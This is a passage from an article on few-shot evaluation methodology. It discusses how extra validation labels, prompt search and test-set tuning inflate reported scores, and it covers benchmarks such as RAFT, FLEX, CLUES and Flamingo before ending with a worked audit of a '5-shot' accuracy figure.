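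Hu and Tang's 2026 experiments show the same problem on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the model started from a one-sentence instruction, its first rewrite brought nearly all the improvement, and the improvement was real: 37 to 39 points on TREC, a question-classification task, whatever the size of the validation set. They then started the search from an instruction that was already competent. Over the four planned runs, the average gains in points were:

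| Task | Validation questions | Gain on validation set | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 questions, the search appeared to produce large gains when there were none. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably help. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias. But a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as large as many of the gains people hope to measure.

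In other searches from 2026, gains shrank on test data but did not disappear. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search on only 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 new ones from 0.702 to 0.781. None of the new tasks shared a topic with the 24, so this is good evidence that a small set can guide a useful search. The size of the validation gain also matters. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a validation gain of 1.3 points, well within the noise expected from repeated selection, became a loss of 0.8 on the test. A gain of 6.0 points exceeded that noise, and 4.4 points of it remained on the test.

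Small development sets can also hide a difference between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but one got ten more right than the other on 120 held-out examples.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether a validation set helps. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite its prompt after seeing its answers to training questions. In some runs they adopted every rewrite. In others they generated three at a time and kept the best only if it beat the old prompt on 50 validation questions. In their main experiment, validation did not significantly improve results on any of three tasks. This is weak evidence, because they ran the validated version only five times per configuration and each comparison had an 18% chance of detecting even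 a large effect.

Melcer and colleagues also replaced the correct training answers with wrong ones, and the final prompts were usually no worse. They think the search mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not answering "unknown". If so, a search can use many labelled questions without learning much from their labels.

### Choosing from ten images

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (September 2026) comes closer to the strict 2021 rule. It studies models that find objects in pictures, using ten annotated images for each kind of material. Its method learns a soft prompt, a few strings of numbers placed between the image and the text. For Google's Gemma-4-12B, the researchers chose the settings on a held-out part of the annotated images and never on the test data.

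Across eight datasets, the chosen settings beat the comparison prompt by an average of 11.0 points out of 100 on the held-out part. On the test data, they beat the unadapted model by only 0.8 points. The held-out gain became a loss on three datasets, while two others accounted for nearly all of the improvement, with gains of 5.8 and 3.9 points.

For another model, Qwen3-VL, the paper reports that held-out scores predicted test performance well. The difference from Gemma may not be due to the models themselves, because the Gemma search also varied the learning rate, the format and the starting values, while the usual Qwen search varied only the prompt's length. The Gemma search therefore had more chances to select a prompt that scored well by luck. The results come from single runs, and repeating a run with a different random seed could change a score by 20–28%.

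### Prompt choice on newer models

Choosing badly matters less if all reasonable prompts work about equally well. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 wordings on seven models and six benchmarks. Under the usual automatic scoring, which compares the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. The researchers then let the model answer freely and had another language model judge whether the answer was correct. The standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with so small a deviation and may be a slip for 1.7.)

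Much of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring. Human checkers broadly confirmed this, finding that all 12 wordings gave the same verdict on 73% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was only 52%, so a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Because the wordings were paraphrases of one another, the experiment provides little evidence about choosing solved examples or adding useful advice.

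*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models within a family are less sensitive to the prompt, and that almost all models trained to follow instructions are less sensitive than the versions without that training. Adding a single solved example also reduces sensitivity substantially. Perez and colleagues had expected prompt selection to get harder with larger models. These results don't test selection directly, but they suggest that choosing a bad prompt now hurts performance less.

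The evidence is mixed, however. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which paraphrasing the prompt changed how models ranked. In another study it reviews, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. That model dates from 2023, but the review also cites evidence that instruction-trained models still do worse with unfamiliar phrasings.

Solved examples now add less for strong models. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four examples typically improved GPT-5.2's text-classification scores by 1–3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. Differences of about one point are also hard to detect, requiring about 300 labelled examples even at the low end of Hu and Tang's range, where two prompts rarely give different results.

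## Evaluation practice: what benchmarks and laboratories adopted

Perez and colleagues ended their paper with four recommendations for researchers who report few-shot results:

1. Report every prompt and hyperparameter considered, and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Count validation examples as training examples. This covers every labelled example that influenced any decision, including the choice of training objective or model architecture.
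3. Once the method is settled, go straight to the test set, and report the number of test runs, ideally one. Validation data may come in afterwards, for experiments that remove part of the method to see what it contributes.
4. Do not inherit settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. Choose them again from the few examples.

The third recommendation changes the usual order, in which researchers check a method on validation data before testing it. When the validation score is disappointing, they are tempted to adjust the method, which then depends on the validation labels.

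Perez and colleagues found that settings chosen from 32 examples did no better than settings picked at random, so a researcher who follows the fourth rule will usually report a lower score than one who copies tuned settings. Readers can't easily tell who followed it. Perez and colleagues suggested that, to enforce the rule, future benchmarks might have to keep large test sets private and release only a few labelled examples.

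### Benchmarks that release only a few labels

Alex, Lifland and colleagues, in *RAFT*, cited the argument that extra validation labels had inflated few-shot scores. Their benchmark, the one on which PET came close to non-expert humans, nearly follows this design. Each of its 11 tasks comes with 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and no validation set. The researchers had found that users of Elicit, a research tool, would label at most about 50 examples when they had a few thousand texts to sort. One task, Banking77, has 77 categories, so at least 27 of them have no labelled example.

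Entrants upload their predictions, and the organisers score them once a week so that nobody learns much from repeated attempts. How well this works depends on the size of the test set. By Li and Long's bound, a team that entered 52 systems fixed in advance and kept the best could gain at most about 2 points of accuracy from luck on a test set of 5,000 texts. On the smallest test set, which has 150, the limit is about 11 points. (RAFT reports F1, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

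The test labels are meant to be private, but Alex and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the labels for nine of the 11 datasets are publicly available elsewhere. Finding them takes some effort, and the organisers discourage it. The rules also let systems search the web, so a system could come across the labels by accident.

The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation to make three choices for their own GPT-3 entry. They knew from Perez and colleagues that this method was unreliable with 50 examples, but considered it one of the best available. Task-specific instructions beat generic ones by 0.04 in average F1, and solved examples similar to the test text beat random ones by 0.03. Both choices used all 550 labels from the 11 tasks. The third choice, the number of examples in the prompt, was more vulnerable to chance because the researchers made it separately for each task.

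Two other benchmarks from 2021 also withhold validation data. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) gives entrants no validation examples or unlabelled texts for the test tasks. Entrants can choose general settings on other tasks, which *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) calls multi-distribution few-shot learning. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides 10, 20 or 30 labelled examples and leaves out a validation set to establish "a true few-shot learning setting". Anyone who needs validation examples has to take them from the training examples.

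Both benchmarks also account for chance in which training examples are drawn. CLUES has five training sets of each size, and entrants report the average and spread of their scores. FLEX has 90 small training sets for each dataset, each with its own test questions. Bragg and colleagues chose that number by simulation. They needed more than 60 training sets for a nominal 95% confidence interval to cover the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Some earlier evaluations had used only one, five or ten.

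One weakness of CLUES is its small test sets. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted people to answer the same questions as the models, which is expensive, so the classification tasks have only 210 test examples each. At that size, the 95% margin of error on one score can be nearly 7 points either way. Perez and colleagues had asked for large test sets, which would narrow that margin.

Some evaluations are designed to compare methods or models fairly without restricting labels so tightly. In the 2022 evaluation of GPS, an automatic prompt search method, every method compared had the same 32 labelled examples. Stanford's HELM, also from 2022, uses the same prompt format and up to five solved examples for every model, and repeats the test with different examples. EleutherAI's widely used evaluation harness includes a ready-made prompt template for each task. A shared prompt stops an evaluator from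 tuning it for a favourite model, but it may still suit one model better than another. It also doesn't show how many labelled examples its writers looked at while writing it.

### Flamingo's untouched benchmarks

DeepMind offers the clearest documented case of influence on a laboratory. Its Flamingo model answers questions about pictures and videos after seeing a few solved examples, called "shots". Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Flamingo* that choosing hyperparameters "implicitly increases the number of shots", and cited Perez and colleagues' warning that ignoring this can inflate few-shot scores.

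The researchers used five of their 16 main benchmarks to make design decisions and kept the other 11 for the final evaluation. For each of the five, they also separated the examples used for development from those used for the final score. This removes selection bias, but the scores on those five still benefit from labels that the "32-shot" description leaves out. On COCO, a picture-captioning benchmark, the researchers judged designs on 5,000 validation images, so by the 2021 rule the 32-shot score used more than 5,000 labelled examples. For the other 11 benchmarks, they made design decisions using only data from other tasks.

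The published scores allow a rough check on whether Flamingo's wins depended on tuning to particular benchmarks. With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the best specially trained systems on two of the five development benchmarks and on four of the ten untouched benchmarks that had such a system to compare with. The success rate is 40% in both groups, so there is no sign that the wins depended on tuning. The comparison is crude because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the strength of the rival systems.

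Alayrac and colleagues also cited the poor results of cross-validation as a reason not to choose a prompt for each benchmark. They used one plain format for questions and another for most other tasks. The exceptions were HatefulMemes, where the prompt included the text in the image, and RareAct, where they reworded the names of actions. They report that they did not use either benchmark to validate design decisions.

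Strictly speaking, however, their "zero-shot" scores used two labels. The prompt contained two answers from the task, with the pictures removed, because the model imitated the answer when given only one.

### The same dispute in image recognition

Researchers who adapt models like CLIP to new image categories have had a similar debate. They count shots per class, so a 16-shot experiment on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, uses 16,000 labelled images. Even so, they used additional labels to choose the settings for many methods.

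Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, trace the habit of tuning on held-out data to several influential methods. The usual protocol, inherited from a method called CoOp, supplies validation images beyond the stated shots. Tip-Adapter, which combines CLIP's own predictions with comparisons to the labelled images, searched for its two settings on the test set. According to Li and colleagues, CLAP's developers showed that leading methods beat a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, only when researchers tuned them for each task on a large validation set. The developers of another probe, LP++, had also noticed tuning on the entire test set.

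To find out what the tuning was worth, Li and colleagues studied methods that blend two descriptions of a class. One is the average of its K labelled images, m. The other is CLIP's representation of a caption such as "a photo of a cat", t. The blend is

p = λm + (1 − λ)t

and the method assigns a new picture to the class whose blend it most resembles. The ratio λ sets how far to trust the labelled images over the caption, and researchers had usually chosen it with extra labels.

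Li and colleagues chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, trying 101 values and keeping the one that classified the most left-out images correctly. Across ten datasets and five models, the resulting accuracy was within 0.9 points of what they got by choosing λ on the test labels.

This task was much easier than the one in the 2021 study, so the apparently opposite results need not conflict. Perez and colleagues used five examples to choose among prompts that could behave very differently. Li and colleagues chose a single ratio on a smooth scale, with at least two labelled images per class, so a dataset with 100 classes gave at least 200 test cases. The estimate was noisiest on EuroSAT with two images per class, where there were only 20 test cases. Choosing a separate ratio for each class, which leaves only K test cases per choice, gave worse results than choosing a single ratio. How well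 cross-validation works therefore depends on the total number of labelled examples and the number of choices they must support, neither of which can be determined from K alone.

Better tuning would not have put the blends ahead of CLAP and LP++. Without any validation data, these two methods beat the blend tuned on the test set by an average of 1.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. Researchers had been using labels they did not count to tune a setting that mattered less than the choice of method.

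Wang, Liu and Kong (2025) wrote in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* that early work had tuned on test sets, but the field was converging on evaluation without validation data. The old results will probably take time to disappear, since every method in their ImageNet comparison except their own, VEST, and three others used the test set for tuning.

VEST looks for validation images in public data instead. It retrieves pictures whose captions mention the right categories, but these are noisy. A search for "lemon", for instance, also brings up a lemon-yellow umbrella. Training on the few proper examples makes the model steadily worse on the retrieved pictures, so choosing by accuracy on them alone would always select the untrained model. Wang and colleagues combine two quantities. One is how far a candidate's accuracy on the training images exceeds that of the worst candidate,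 and the other is the same difference on the retrieved images. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2ab / (a + b)

It is high only when both a and b are fairly high, so both a model that has learned nothing and one that has memorised its training images score low.

They used this score to choose how many layers of the model to retrain, and chose four. Retraining four layers gave 73.35% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet test images, compared with 73.41% for the best number of layers. It also gave the best average accuracy on unusual kinds of test images, such as sketches. This is impressive for a method without a labelled validation set. However, the paper justifies details of the formula by the accuracy they give on these same test sets. If those results also guided its design, the ImageNet results reflect some indirect tuning, and the paper's other four benchmarks are a cleaner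 check.

### When tuning is the right thing to measure

Most research on automatic prompt search instead assumed, as Schneider and colleagues did, that a labelled validation set would be available. Using one breaks the strict rule against extra labelled data only if someone presents the result as learning from a handful of examples. A company with thousands of labelled customer messages will use them to choose its prompt, so an evaluation that forbids this would underestimate the accuracy the company can expect.

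An evaluator may also want to know what a model can do at its best. A low score with an arbitrary prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability, because another prompt might bring it out. This is a good reason to search widely, provided that the evaluator discloses the labels used in the search and computes the final score on fresh data. Even a thorough search gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, since an untried prompt might work better.

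Tuning on the test set is sometimes legitimate. Li and colleagues did it to find the highest accuracy that any blending ratio could reach, and they labelled the result as an upper bound that no real user could obtain. The tuning biased the comparison in favour of the blends, which strengthens the finding that they were less accurate than linear probes. Reporting the same number as the headline score of a new method would have been misleading.

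Perez and colleagues accepted that where labels are cheap, the simplest solution is to collect more for validation. To test whether those labels are better used for tuning a prompt or training a model, researchers can try both approaches on a given task with the same labels.

### Auditing a "5-shot" score

Suppose a paper reports that a model classifies customer complaints with "71% accuracy, 5-shot". The researchers put five labelled examples in the prompt, wrote 20 versions of the instructions and kept the version that did best on 500 other labelled complaints. An audit might find these invented figures:

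| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 5 |
| Labelled examples used to choose the prompt | 500 |
| Total labels used | 505 |
| Average accuracy of the 20 prompts on the 500 examples | 64% |
| Accuracy of the winning prompt on the 500 examples | 71% |
| Accuracy of the winning prompt on 1,000 fresh examples | 70% |

The headline score should be the 70% on fresh examples, with a margin of about 3 points either way, because the 71% includes selection bias. By Hu and Tang's formula, about 1 or 2 points of the winning prompt's 7-point lead would be luck, depending on how much the prompts' errors overlap. The labels on the fresh examples don't count towards the 505, because the researchers didn't use them to make any decisions.

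The "5-shot" label needs a larger correction. A user with only five labeled examples could not have known which of the 20 prompts to pick, and should expect their average score, 64%. The researchers can safely calculate that average on the original 500 examples because it involves no selection. Using those 500 extra labels to choose a prompt therefore gained about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4, partly because the two scores come from different examples. To measure the gain more precisely, the researchers could run the other 19 prompts on the fresh examples after recording the final score.

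A full report fits in two sentences: "The model scored 70% (±3) on 1,000 fresh examples in a single test run, using 5 labelled examples in the prompt and 500 to choose among 20 prompts. The average prompt scored 64% on the 500." The paper should also print all 20 prompts. For a table with little space, Bragg and colleagues write "16/16" to mean 16 training examples per class and 16 more for validation. The example above would be "5/500", using totals instead of counts per class.

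The number of labels used also determines which methods a score can fairly be compared with. The 70% can be compared with results from other methods that had 505 labels, such as a classifier trained on all of them, and the 64% with results from methods that had five. If a later paper reuses the selected prompt on the same task, its score also depends on the 505 labels, even if the researchers never saw the 500 used to select the prompt.
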